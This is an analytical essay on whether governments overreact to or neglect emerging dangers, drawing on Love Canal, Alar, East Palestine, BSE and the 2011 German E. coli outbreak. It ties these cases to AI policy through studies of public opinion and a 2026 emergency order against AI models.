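In this example, needless interventions outnumber ignored dangers by 90 to 40. The ignored dangers still do more damage in total if each does more than 2.25 times as much damage as a needless intervention. Kaivanto (2025) argues that the precautionary principle and its rival, the "innovation principle", are compatible in their weaker forms. In those forms, both require governments to consider the losses from wrongly blocking an AI system as well as those from wrongly allowing one.

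Choosing cases before knowing how they turned out remedies the selection problem. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) came closest to this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They compiled 2,878 distinct risks from 252 sources, mostly academic, and drew 100 at random. They avoided using news coverage or existing rules as sources, because those would leave out dangers that nobody had yet regulated. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if neither were stricter or they could not tell.

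The average difference in strictness over all years and risks was close to zero. The two sides scored the same throughout for 33 of the 100 risks, though the researchers had found no rules at all for 12 of those. After about 1990 there was at most a slight shift towards greater European strictness.

David Vogel, a political scientist who studied prominent cases such as genetically modified food, concluded that around 1990 Europe and America swapped places in how strictly they regulated risks, partly because public opinion changed. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied that only five of their 100 risks followed that pattern. Vogel objected that he had meant important risks caused by businesses. In a preliminary check of the business-caused risks in their sample, Wiener and colleagues found the pattern in only about 6%.

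They found that differences between the two sides came more from particular crises, public responses and institutions than from any general change in attitude. This fits the view that publicity can influence individual rules, and it also shows how far a few well-known cases can mislead.

The random sample can't show which error is more common, because it compares Europe with America and doesn't compare either with the right level of caution. A danger that both neglected for 35 years would have scored zero. The scoring also gave every risk equal weight and covered rules as written, not as enforced.

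### What messages about AI change

The best evidence on AI is about opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

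This evidence counts against one version of the wrong-remedy view, which holds that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination or fraud. It doesn't settle whether governments get distracted, because a committee has more trouble holding hearings on two issues than a person has worrying about both, and because reading a headline in a survey is different from seeing months of coverage.

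Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about *hallucinations*, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. Users who perceived more hallucination also tended to perceive more media hype, and those who perceived more hype tended to see AI as riskier. Those users were more inclined to share information but no more inclined to check it. If media hype caused this pattern, publicity would be spreading alarm without making people better at judging whether it is justified. However, the survey shows only that the answers were correlated, and people who already distrust AI may simply notice more mistakes and more hype.

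Public worry is also an unreliable measure of overreaction. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI specialists to rate possible AI developments drawn from a list of 71. The specialists saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, so a government that followed public opinion would probably be more cautious than one that followed these specialists. But another study that Brauner and colleagues cite found that people who knew more about ChatGPT, or had more education, tended to see more risk in AI, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the public's concern.

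None of these studies measured what governments did. A headline can raise concern about AI without making it the issue people vote on, and officials may ignore that concern if voters care more about something else. There is little evidence about the timing and content of AI laws beyond the bills that followed the Hugging Face break-in, and most of those were proposals lawmakers already had.

### How researchers could find out

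To measure how the break-in changed opinion, pollsters would need to have asked the same question just before the attack became public and again soon after OpenAI's disclosure. The question would have to name remedies, such as audits or a power to shut models down, because a rise in general concern about AI could lead to either.

Eisensee and Strömberg's method could test whether coverage affects official action. Researchers would compare AI safety findings released during an election or a war with similar ones released in quiet weeks. If officials opened fewer inquiries or held fewer hearings after the findings that competed with other news, less coverage would be the likely reason. Some companies may bury bad news in a busy week, so the researchers should include only findings whose release date the company did not control. There have been too few emergency orders to study this way, but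 there may soon be enough hearings and official letters.

To compare how often governments take needless measures with how often they fail to take justified ones, researchers would need a register of warnings that includes those the press never reported. Testing whether news coverage drives decisions requires a similar register. Specialists who did not know what governments had done would judge which measures were justified by the evidence available at the time. Researchers could then count both errors in the same set of warnings.

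## Chemical scares and who assessed the evidence

Nobody keeps such a register, so the best evidence on how to avoid both errors comes from emergencies in which someone later worked out who had examined what, and when. Three American cases involve chemicals. At Love Canal in 1980, a weak study became public and the federal government declared an emergency within days. In 1989, campaigners and regulators published very different estimates of the cancer risk from Alar, a chemical used on apples. In East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, officials burned a toxic cargo without hearing from the experts who knew it best.

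### Love Canal, May 1980

Hooker Chemical buried industrial waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and the city later built a school and houses around it. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and told pregnant women and children under two to leave. Five days later President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency, which helped move the 239 families closest to the dump, according to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022). Families further away stayed, and many campaigned to leave too.

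In January 1980 Biogenics, a Houston laboratory working for the EPA, took blood from 36 residents and looked for damaged chromosomes. It judged the results abnormal for 11 of them. In its report, the lab linked the damage to the dump and told residents they faced a higher risk of cancer, miscarriage and children with birth defects. It also advised prudence because it had not tested a control group at the same time.

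The results leaked in May, and the American College of Environmental Lawyers (2021) traces the second relocation to that leak. Residents panicked and briefly held two EPA employees hostage. On 21 May Carter declared another emergency so that the federal and state governments could temporarily move about 700 families.

The missing control group mattered because everyone has some chromosome damage, which colds, X-rays and sunlight can cause. If the laboratory would have judged 10% of similar people elsewhere abnormal, a group of 36 would contain 11 or more abnormal results by chance only about once in 1,800 tries, and the finding would be alarming. If the usual share were 25%, this would happen more than once in four tries. Biogenics compared the residents with people it had studied earlier, but laboratory conditions also affect the count, so the comparison couldn't show whether the residents'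 results were unusual.

On the day Carter acted, a panel of geneticists working for the federal health department reported that the study did not support even tentative conclusions. The panel had only the written report, because the scientist in charge would not release his data unless he could choose one of the panel's members. In June, another panel, commissioned by the EPA, reached the same conclusion, as did a review in the journal *Science*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Polluted science at Love Canel*.

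The state's governor, Hugh Carey, appointed five doctors to review all the health evidence. In October their Panel to Review Scientific Studies (1980) wrote that the EPA should never have launched such a study without asking independent scientists to check the design, and should have had the results reviewed before releasing them. Some specialists dismissed the work, but Marguery Shaw, a geneticist at the University of Texas, re-examined the slides and confirmed the laboratory's readings in all essential details. That suggests the damage was there, but it doesn't show that the dump caused it.

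The relocation was better justified than the study. In its announcement, EPA (1980) conceded that the health studies were preliminary and that it would normally wait for independent review before disrupting families, but argued that prudence justified moving people while it did better research. Its review had found that more people at Love Canal were directly exposed to a wider range of chemicals, at high levels, than at other abandoned waste sites.

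Carey's panel found no evidence of acute illness and thought that long-term effects were neither established nor ruled out. It still called the situation a "genuine emergency" for psychological and economic reasons as well as public health ones. Homes had lost nearly all their value, so frightened families could not simply sell and move. This argument holds even if the chromosome result was wrong, although official alarm had contributed to that loss of value.

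Some of that alarm came from the wording of a legal test that was meant to restrict emergency action but encouraged officials to exaggerate. The health commissioner could use his emergency powers in 1978 only after finding "great and imminent peril", and the state also needed to persuade the federal government to pay. The state then published a brochure that called Love Canal a "public health time bomb". The panel accepted that the state had a reason for such language but did not think the reason was good enough.

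The 1980 decision does fairly well at first on the four questions. Officials knew the evidence was weak and admitted it. Moving residents temporarily was a proportionate response to an uncertain danger, and it was provisional on paper, since the EPA expected to finish definitive studies within a few months. But the studies took far longer, and governments began buying the homes before the results arrived. The move that officials had presented as temporary became part of a permanent response, and governments spent about $300 million in total at Love Canal on research, cleanup and relocation.

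The controlled chromosome study, the federal Centers for Disease Control's *Cytogenetic Patterns in Persons Living near Love Canal*, used blood taken between December 1981 and February 1982. It compared 46 current and former residents with 44 matched people from another part of the city. The analysts did not know whose samples they were reading. They found no significant difference, even for the 17 people whom Biogenics had also tested. However, damage from chemicals may fade, and the researchers had no measure of each person's exposure.

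Later research has not settled whether the dump made people ill. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, could not show that former residents' overall death rate between 1979 and 1996 differed from that of the rest of the state or county. In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), the same team found 304 cancers among 5,052 people and higher rates of some kinds, but with so few cases the figures for any single kind are unreliable. Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*, reported that the state's preliminary findings also included more birth defects than expected. Some former residents complained that the state had left many people out of its research. Kuran and Sunstein's reading of Love Canal as an availability cascade may therefore describe how the fear spread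 without showing that it was baseless.

### Alar, 1989

Apple growers sprayed trees with Alar (daminozide) to keep the fruit from dropping early and help it store well. One of its breakdown products, UDMH, caused tumours in mice. According to the American Council on Science and Health (2009), a group that campaigns against what it sees as groundless health scares, the researcher behind the early tests gave the animals several times the highest dose they could tolerate. A government test of Alar itself in 1978 found an effect too weak for the EPA to use in estimating the risk.

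The EPA proposed a ban on Alar in 1985, but its outside scientific advisers judged the studies inadequate, and the agency asked for new tests instead. *All About Alar*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental campaign group, attributes the retreat to politics. By 1986 the baby-food maker Gerber and the juice maker Mott's had stopped accepting apples treated with Alar, and by 1989 Maine and Massachusetts had banned it on apples meant for baby food.

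The new tests were also open to criticism. The American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary* reports that 80% of the male mice in one study died early from poisoning, not cancer. But on 1 February 1989 the EPA announced a phase-out that would end in July 1990. The council calls this an order, while NRDC calls it a proposal that the agency failed to carry through. In May the EPA was still discussing how long it needed to complete a cancellation, so it had probably started the process but not finished it.

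NRDC had prepared a report, *Intolerable Risk*, on pesticides in children's food. Its public relations firm offered the findings exclusively to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which broadcast them on 26 February to an estimated 40 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Other outlets then covered the story. Apple purchases fell by 50–60% by some estimates, and growers reported losses of $100 million, according to a HuffPost article sympathetic to the campaign.

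NRDC estimated that Alar would give cancer to 250 of every million exposed children, against the EPA's 45 per million. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends NRDC, explains part of the gap. NRDC used a 1985 diet survey, which was smaller but more recent than the 1977 data, and it estimated children's risk separately. The EPA had treated the whole population as adults, although small children eat far more apple products for their weight. Critics objected that NRDC had taken its UDMH potency figure from the old tests that the EPA's advisers had rejected.

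The choice between these estimates affects whether there was an emergency. If a risk of 45 per million builds up evenly over a 70-year life, the 18 months of the planned phase-out would add about one cancer per million people. If a risk of 250 per million instead builds up over, say, six years of early childhood, the same 18 months would add about 60 per million. The phase-out was easily fast enough if the first estimate is right, but parents had good reason to object to the delay if the second is.

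The EPA kept to the first view. The Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reported that in May the agency said the risk during a cancellation was not unreasonably high. But in the same announcement, the EPA admitted that it had underestimated how widely growers used Alar and raised its estimate to 15% of the apple crop, which was still lower than some campaigners' estimates.

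Alar's maker, Uniroyal, stopped selling it for American food crops in June 1989, before the EPA had finished its review. In the early 1990s the agency roughly halved its estimate of the potency of UDMH but still considered it a probable human carcinogen. The agency had earlier overestimated the chemical's potency and underestimated the amount in the food supply.

People who fear overreaction can cite the mouse doses, the publicity firm, the ruined sales and the lower estimate of potency. People who fear neglect can cite an agency that first proposed a ban in 1985 and had not imposed one four years later, and companies that had decided the chemical was not worth the trouble before any broadcast. These facts are compatible, because a danger can be real but small, and can be slow to get official attention before it becomes the subject of a panic.

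The critics' favorite comparison comes from the biochemist Bruce Ames, who pointed out in *Science* in 1989 that plants make their own pesticides. The Scientist's *Man-Made and Natural Carcinogens* adds that natural carcinogens in food get little publicity. This is a good reason to doubt that apples were unusually dangerous. It is a weaker reason to keep using Alar, because growers can stop spraying it but cannot stop plants from making their own chemicals.

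According to the EPA, about 85% of the crop had no Alar on it. Shoppers couldn't tell which apples were treated, so many avoided all of them, and most of the growers who lost sales had probably done nothing to cause the alarm. Their losses were a ripple effect of the alarm, not the result of a government order. A reliable label or a quick programme of residue tests could have prevented much of the damage without settling the dispute over the mouse studies.

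### East Palestine, February 2023

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed and caught fire in East Palestine. Five of its tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that can cause cancer and is used to make plastic. The railroad's contractors feared *polymerisation*, a reaction in which the molecules join into chains and release heat that could burst a sealed tank. After officials evacuated people nearby, crews used explosives on 6 February to open all five cars and burned the contents, a procedure known as a "vent and burn". The fire sent up a black cloud visible for miles.

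The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in June 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), experts from OxyVinyls, the company that made the vinyl chloride, testified that they were certain the feared reaction was not happening. The local fire chief, who was in charge at the scene, never heard this. He had 13 minutes to decide, according to the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy. The NTSB blamed the railroad and its contractors for failing to pass on OxyVinyls' dissent.

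Ohio's governor and the responders said they thought an explosion was probably imminent, given what they knew that day. Norfolk Southern still defends the decision to burn the vinyl chloride. FreightWaves' *NTSB issues 31 new recommendations in wake of East Palestine wreck* quotes the company's statement that burning was the only way to protect the town, and that polymerisation was one of several signs of a possible explosion. The contractors were among only three firms certified to handle vinyl chloride emergencies. Their expertise makes it harder to blame the fire chief for trusting them, but it doesn't explain why he heard only their opinion.

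If the NTSB is right, the burn was an overreaction even though the man who approved it behaved reasonably. OxyVinyls' view counts as available evidence because someone could have put its experts on the phone. The burn also fails the question about provisional measures in a way the other two cases don't, because a fire can't be undone after a review, so all the checking has to happen first.

The NTSB traced this decision to what the people in the command post knew and how little time they thought they had. Reporters were covering the derailment, but their coverage does not explain the mistake, since the fire chief would not have known what the manufacturer thought even without it. The AI order of June 2026 had some of the same features, including a 90-minute deadline and a dispute over whether the people deciding had listened to the company that knew the model best.

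### An investigator with no regulatory role

The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot write regulations, fine companies or prosecute anyone. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in the 1970s, reasoning that an accident investigator may have to criticise the regulator. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which should make witnesses somewhat more willing to talk. At East Palestine it had no earlier decision of its own to defend, so it could find fault with a burn that a governor and a railroad both supported.

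The NTSB came under pressure despite its independence. Inside Climate News' *NTSB Says Norfolk Southern Threatened Staff* reports Homendy's complaint about the railroad's conduct during the investigation. The board made 31 recommendations, which regulators and companies can ignore. It took 16 months to reach its conclusions, so they can improve later decisions but came too late for the people who had to choose on 6 February.

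METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in is the closest equivalent in AI so far, and it came out much faster. But METR entered OpenAI's offices by agreement, let the company redact material, and did not assess the safeguards. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have insisted on assessing them.

### Review before release

Love Canal suggests a way to check evidence before damage is done. Carey's panel recommended a standing committee of 10 to 15 scientists to examine studies while researchers were still planning them and read all reports before the state published them. The panel wanted the committee to be permanent because it expected the problem to last and similar ones to appear elsewhere in the state. A permanent committee would also have been in place when the chromosome study leaked. Carey did not create the panel until two weeks after the second emergency.

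Such a review can be quick. The federal geneticists judged the chromosome study within days of the leak, using only the written report. If the EPA had asked them first, residents might have learned at the same time that 11 people had unusual results and that the results could not be interpreted. That message would have been less frightening and more accurate.

The harder problem is who chooses the reviewers. In a book on Love Canal, the sociologist Adeline Levine attacked the way Carey's panel was set up. *Does Time Bring Perspective?* (Edelstein 2001) summarises her argument that the state health department controlled the review and regulated four of the five institutions where panel members worked as administrators, while its own conduct was among the things the panel was judging. Levine also accused the panel of ignoring literature and dismissing the work of Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher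 who helped the residents, although a federal review had assessed that work favourably.

The panel had real objections to Paigen's work, which used questionnaires, lacked proper controls and did not confirm the reported illnesses medically. Yet Edelstein notes that the health department's own scientists also found more harm to unborn children in the wet parts of the neighbourhood, where Paigen thought the chemicals had spread. Edelstein concludes that the evidence was never definitive either way and that precaution still justified protecting people.

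Review can also delay bad news. The EPA's advisers may have been right about the mouse studies in 1985, but Alar stayed on apples while the agency waited for better studies. A fixed deadline would reduce this risk, as would a rule letting authors publish with the reviewers' criticisms attached. Later checks also help. In December 1982, for example, New York's senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, to examine the basis for a federal decision on whether people could live in the Love Canal area again.

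### Separating assessment from management

The EPA paid for the chromosome study, announced the relocation and planned the follow-up research. An agency in that position can let the action it wants to take influence its reading of the evidence. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, addressed this problem in its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book after its cover.

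The Red Book divided risk assessment into four steps: deciding whether something can cause harm, estimating how the harm grows with the dose, estimating how much people are exposed to, and describing the overall risk with its uncertainties. It treated risk management as a separate task. The committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before deciding, and to have outside scientists review it. It also wanted guidelines set in advance for the assumptions that fill gaps in the data, so that officials could not choose assumptions to suit each decision.

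Some had proposed moving assessment from the regulators to a single central body. The committee rejected this, partly because assessors cut off from the regulators might answer questions that nobody needed answered. Europe later went further than the committee and set up a separate agency to assess food risks. The most important distinction in the Red Book is between statements about what the evidence shows and statements about what to do in response. Blum's announcement at Love Canal came close to respecting it when she called the studies preliminary and relied on prudence. But the phrase "mounting evidence of resulting health effects" made the scientific case sound stronger than the EPA knew it to be.

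Critics reply that values enter the assessment anyway. The choice of whether to estimate children's risk separately, as NRDC did and the EPA did not, affects whose danger the government counts, even though it looks technical. The same is true of how much proof to require before calling a chemical harmful, since a stricter standard protects growers from false alarms but makes it easier to miss dangers to children. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy, reviewed the policy analyst Allan Mazur's book on Love Canal in Issues in Science and Technology (*Love Canal revisited*). She criticised him for assuming that the rules of good science are always clear, when scientists themselves dispute them.

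There is also a political objection to the separation. Conley, in a Princeton dissertation based partly on internal company documents, argues that industries were a driving force in moving environmental debate towards technical language about costs and risks. If so, the separation may have helped the side that could afford more experts. It may still be useful, because campaign groups can also use published assessments, and NRDC's strongest point against the EPA was a criticism of its method.

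The usual response has been to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management but stop isolating assessors from managers. In 1997 a presidential and congressional commission recommended that the people affected by a risk take part at every stage, and in 2009 the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* called for managers and assessors to agree at the outset on the purpose of the assessment. Managers may then ask which options to compare but may not tell the assessors what to find. Residents could have told the EPA in January 1980 that they wanted to know whether to move, a question that a test of 36 people with no controls could not have answered.

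In East Palestine, the fire chief had to decide with no way to hear from the assessors who knew vinyl chloride best, and without the few extra minutes he needed to ask why the experts disagreed. The problem was this lack of contact and time, rather than anyone's politics distorting the chemistry.

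## Food scares and provisional measures

European governments rebuilt their food safety system after mad cow disease, and later scares tested the new system. Food is therefore one of the few fields where we can see both what officials learned from a badly handled danger and whether the lesson lasted.

### Ten years of reassurance

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Cattle had caught it from feed made from the remains of other cattle. The government asked a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood whether people could catch it too. The working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

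As a precaution, the government banned the feed in July 1988, and in November 1989 it banned the use in human food of brain, spinal cord and other tissues likely to carry the infection. But in public, ministers and officials kept saying that the risk was remote, and they seldom mentioned Southwood's caveat. In May 1990, soon after a pet cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

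Reassurance that beef was safe probably weakened the precautions. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard it had little reason to think that removing every piece of spinal cord saved lives. In 1995, inspectors making surprise visits found many slaughterhouses breaking the rules.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease, in ten unusually young patients. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The Daily Mirror had broken the news that morning. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef to any country. The new disease, variant CJD (vCJD), has since killed 178 people in Britain.

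Britain challenged the export ban in the European Court of Justice and lost in 1998. The court held that officials could act before the seriousness of a risk was fully apparent. That seems fair for March 1996, when nobody could say how many people were infected. But the ban stayed in force for more than three years, and the last restrictions ended only in 2006.

### The Phillips Inquiry

A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk to humans was remote, and they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they campaigned to reassure people. The inquiry called the campaign a mistake, because people felt betrayed when the government announced in March 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans, and they became less willing to believe official statements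 about risk.

Scientific advisers contributed to this. The Independent reported that the inquiry found expert committees had repeatedly softened their assessments for fear of alarming the public. The inquiry recommended that they stop, and that governments take precautions when a new disease might affect people, since "uncertainty can justify action".

In the BSE case, fear of overreaction helped cause underreaction. This is a problem for the proposal by Breyer and others to give more decisions to experts insulated from public opinion. The BSE experts were fairly well insulated, but they still worried about public opinion and adjusted the science to manage it.

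The inquiry's conclusion about trust is harder to test. Its members knew that people had died, which may have made the reassurance look worse than it would have in 1990. They also had no similar country to compare against where officials had admitted their doubts from the start. Still, lost trust is a plausible reason why ministers later acted so nervously, for example when they set up the inquiry into mobile phone masts in 1999.

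### Two agencies and one regulation

Britain opened the Food Standards Agency in April 2000. Until then, the agriculture ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers. The agency's board meets in public and can publish its advice to ministers, so a minister who rejects that advice has to do so openly. Just Food, a trade publication, described the agency as giving the independent advice that had been missing during the BSE crisis.

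The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) followed two years later. It assesses risks but cannot ban anything. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the European Union law that created it, defines risk assessment by the same four steps as the American Red Book of 1983 and treats risk management as a separate process. The Commission and national governments must take EFSA's opinions into account, but may also weigh costs, ethics and whether a control is practical.

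Several provisions of the EU's General Food Law read like answers to the Phillips Inquiry. EFSA must publish its opinions immediately after adopting them, and always include minority opinions. It may never keep its conclusions about foreseeable health effects confidential, and its experts must declare their interests. Under Article 10, authorities with reasonable grounds to suspect that a food is dangerous must take appropriate steps to tell the public what the food is and what they are doing about it.

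A dispute over British beef had shown that a central scientific body might not be enough to settle disagreements. When the EU reopened its market in 1999, France kept its ban because its new national food agency disagreed with the Commission's scientists, and lifted it only in 2002. The regulation therefore includes a procedure meant to resolve conflicting scientific opinions, or at least to set out the disagreement clearly for those who have to decide.

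The regulation took the idea of provisional measures from the Commission's 2000 communication and made it binding. It also added separate powers for emergencies, with different conditions and time limits.

| Power | Who can use it | Condition | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7, precaution | EU or national authorities | An assessment of the available information points to possible harm, but the science is uncertain | Review within a "reasonable period" |
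| Article 53, ordinary procedure | The Commission, with a committee of national representatives | The food is evidently likely to be a serious risk, and national measures cannot contain it | No general deadline |
| Article 53, urgent procedure | The Commission alone, after consulting the country concerned | The same | Confirm, change, extend or revoke the measure within 10 working days, and publish the reasons without delay |
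| Article 54 | A member state that has asked the Commission to act, if the Commission has not done so | An official warning to the Commission that emergency measures are needed | The Commission puts the measure to the committee within 10 working days |

The urgent procedure treats stopping sales and keeping them stopped as separate decisions. Officials can stop sales on weak evidence, but within two weeks they must defend the measure before representatives of every member state. The US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no such deadline, and the government did not publish its reasons when it issued the order.

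The other deadlines are looser. The timing of a review under Article 7 depends on the kind of research needed to settle the question, so a measure can last for years if the research is slow. Under Article 54, the Commission must start discussing a national ban within 10 working days, but the country may keep the ban until the EU adopts its own measure.

Governments also cannot avoid the stricter conditions for an emergency by appealing to general precaution. Italy banned the growing of a genetically modified maize in July 2013, and that September EFSA found nothing new in the evidence Italy had submitted. Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, planted the maize despite the ban and was prosecuted. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a country could take this kind of emergency measure only if a serious risk was evidently likely, and that scientific uncertainty alone was not enough.

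The *rapid alert system* links the Commission, EFSA and the member states. A country that withdraws a food because of a health risk must notify the Commission immediately and explain why, and the Commission must pass the notice to all the others at once. The country must send further information if it later changes or withdraws the measure. The system dates from 1979, and the 2002 regulation extended it to animal feed. Nobody has to check a warning before it goes out, so the system is fast but can spread a mistake across Europe within hours.

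### What counts as a scientific basis

In September 2002 an EU court explained what evidence a precautionary measure needs. The case concerned virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it, spread to people and make related medicines useless. In 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that Danish evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. EU ministers banned this use of the drug anyway, and Pfizer sued.

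Pfizer lost, but the court set limits on precaution. Officials may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first obtain a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, even if it cannot prove that the danger is real or determine its size. They may reject their advisers' conclusion, since scientists are not accountable to voters, but only if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The ministers had met this requirement by relying on other parts of the committee's report and on studies by international bodies.

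In a companion case on the same day, the court upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although ministers had not asked the committee about that drug. It accepted that they had enough other scientific evidence, but said such cases should be exceptional. The judgments therefore require officials to have evidence and explain how they used it, but give them wide freedom over what to conclude. Courts also rule years later. The Pfizer judgment came almost four years after the ban, too late to correct an emergency decision in time to limit its effects.

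### Relaxing a rule after the panic

Britain's ban on beef from older cattle tested whether officials could lift a precaution with the care they should take in imposing one. BSE takes years to develop, so younger cattle rarely carry much infection. On 20 March 1996 the government's Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC) recommended that licensed plants remove the bones from cattle older than 30 months. As farmers and retailers tried to win back customers, ministers went further and within weeks banned the sale of all beef from these animals.

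The ban cost £300–400 million a year, according to the Food Standards Agency's *The review of the OTM rule* (2005). BSE was in decline by 2002, and other EU countries allowed beef from older cattle if the animal tested negative and slaughterhouses had removed the riskiest tissues. The agency opened a review in July 2002 at a public meeting of about 120 people.

A group that included farmers, meat traders, vets and consumer representatives first decided which options the scientists should model. Researchers at Imperial College estimated how much infected beef each option would let into the food supply and how many people would die as a result. Government vets built a second model to catch errors in the first, and SEAC reviewed the results. The group then weighed the risk against the cost, the agency's board debated its report in public, and ministers made the final decision.

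The first estimate was that replacing the ban with testing would cause about 0.03 extra cases of vCJD over 60 years, with an upper limit of 1.9. The modellers had deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that past exposure to BSE would eventually cause 5,000 cases. On 10 July 2003 the board advised ministers that testing could replace the ban.

Then a survey of stored tonsils and appendixes suggested that more people might carry the infection than doctors had thought. SEAC's members disagreed about what this meant, and the committee said so in its published statement. The modellers reran the analysis with the more worrying figures and assumed that the survey had detected only half of those infected. Farmers Weekly's *OTMS end is still 'justified'* reported that the worst case rose to 2.5 extra cases over 60 years. On 6 July 2004 the board confirmed its advice, but asked ministers to wait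 until an independent group had checked that the testing would work.

If keeping the ban for the six years covered by the estimate had cost £1.8–2.4 billion more than testing, then even in the worst case it would have cost roughly £700–960 million to prevent each case of vCJD. Subtracting the cost of testing would lower this figure, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

EFSA separately agreed that the ban was unnecessary for cattle born after July 1996, by which time Britain had tightened its feed controls. After the independent check, the board gave its final approval on 15 August 2005, and the government accepted it a month later, according to a briefing from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The ban ended on 7 November 2005, although cattle born before August 1996 stayed out of the food supply permanently.

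The review did well on the fourth question, whether the measure changed with the evidence. Officials published figures that seemed to favour lifting the ban, then redid the work in public when new evidence weighed against it. A government that followed the old habit might have played down the tissue survey, and one that feared headlines about mad cow disease might have dropped the reform.

The review was also slow. The 28 months between the board's first advice and the end of the ban cost roughly £700–930 million, although the time spent on the tissue survey and the testing checks was not wasted. The case shows that careful assessment can end an old precaution when the danger is shrinking and there is no deadline. It provides little evidence of how the same process would work in the first week of a crisis.

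The committees were less separate than their sequence suggests, because some people served on several of them. The agency's chairman, John Krebs, also chaired the stakeholder group and sat on the risk assessment group. Peter Smith chaired both SEAC and the risk assessment group whose work SEAC reviewed, and he was a member of the stakeholder group. This overlap helped the groups understand one another, but a mistaken assumption by Krebs or Smith could have passed through several stages unchallenged. The second model and the outside reviewers protected better against such mistakes.

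### The cucumbers of Hamburg

On 21 May 2011 Germany reported an outbreak of O104:H4, a rare and dangerous strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Epidemiologie des EHEC O104:H4/HUS-Ausbruchs in Deutschland, Mai bis Juli 2011* counts more than 3,800 people ill and 53 dead, mainly in northern Germany. About 855 patients developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, which can destroy the kidneys. *Epidemic profile of Shiga-toxin-producing Escherichia coli O104:H4 outbreak in Germany* gives a slightly different count of 3,816 cases and 54 deaths.

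Germany had its own scientific body for food, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), created after the BSE crisis. On 25 May it joined the national public health institute in advising people, especially in the north, not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or leaf lettuce. Investigators had interviewed patients in Hamburg and found they had eaten these foods more often than healthy people had.

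The next day Hamburg's health minister, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, announced that the city's laboratory had identified Spanish cucumbers as a source. The laboratory had found toxin-producing *E. coli* on them but had not yet established that the bacteria were the strain making people ill. The announcement set off an EU-wide alert, and sales slumped across the continent, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011).

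The BfR then tested four samples and found O104:H4 in none of them (BfR, *EHEC germs on Spanish cucumbers do not correspond to the pathogen type*). Two did contain a different toxin-producing strain, so Hamburg had reason to take those cucumbers off sale, but it was wrong to say that they had caused the outbreak. By 1 June officials were calling the warnings against Spanish vegetables premature, according to DW's *E. coli on the mind* (2011).

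The true source was harder to find because few of the first patients remembered eating sprouts, which restaurants often scatter over a salad. So investigators studied groups who had eaten at the same restaurant, using the orders and the kitchen's recipes to work out what each person had been served. Everyone who had fallen ill had been served sprouts. Meanwhile, officials in neighbouring Lower Saxony traced deliveries from affected restaurants and canteens back to one sprout grower.

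On 5 June, Lower Saxony named sprouts as the suspected source of the outbreak, before any laboratory had found the strain on them. When early tests came back negative, its officials told reporters that sprouts were still "the best lead we have", according to Medical Xpress (2011). On 10 June the federal authorities agreed that sprouts were the source and withdrew their advice against eating salad vegetables. EFSA's *Shiga toxin-producing E. coli (STEC) O104:H4 2011 outbreaks in Europe* reports that investigators could attribute every group of cases for which they had enough information to sprouts from one grower.

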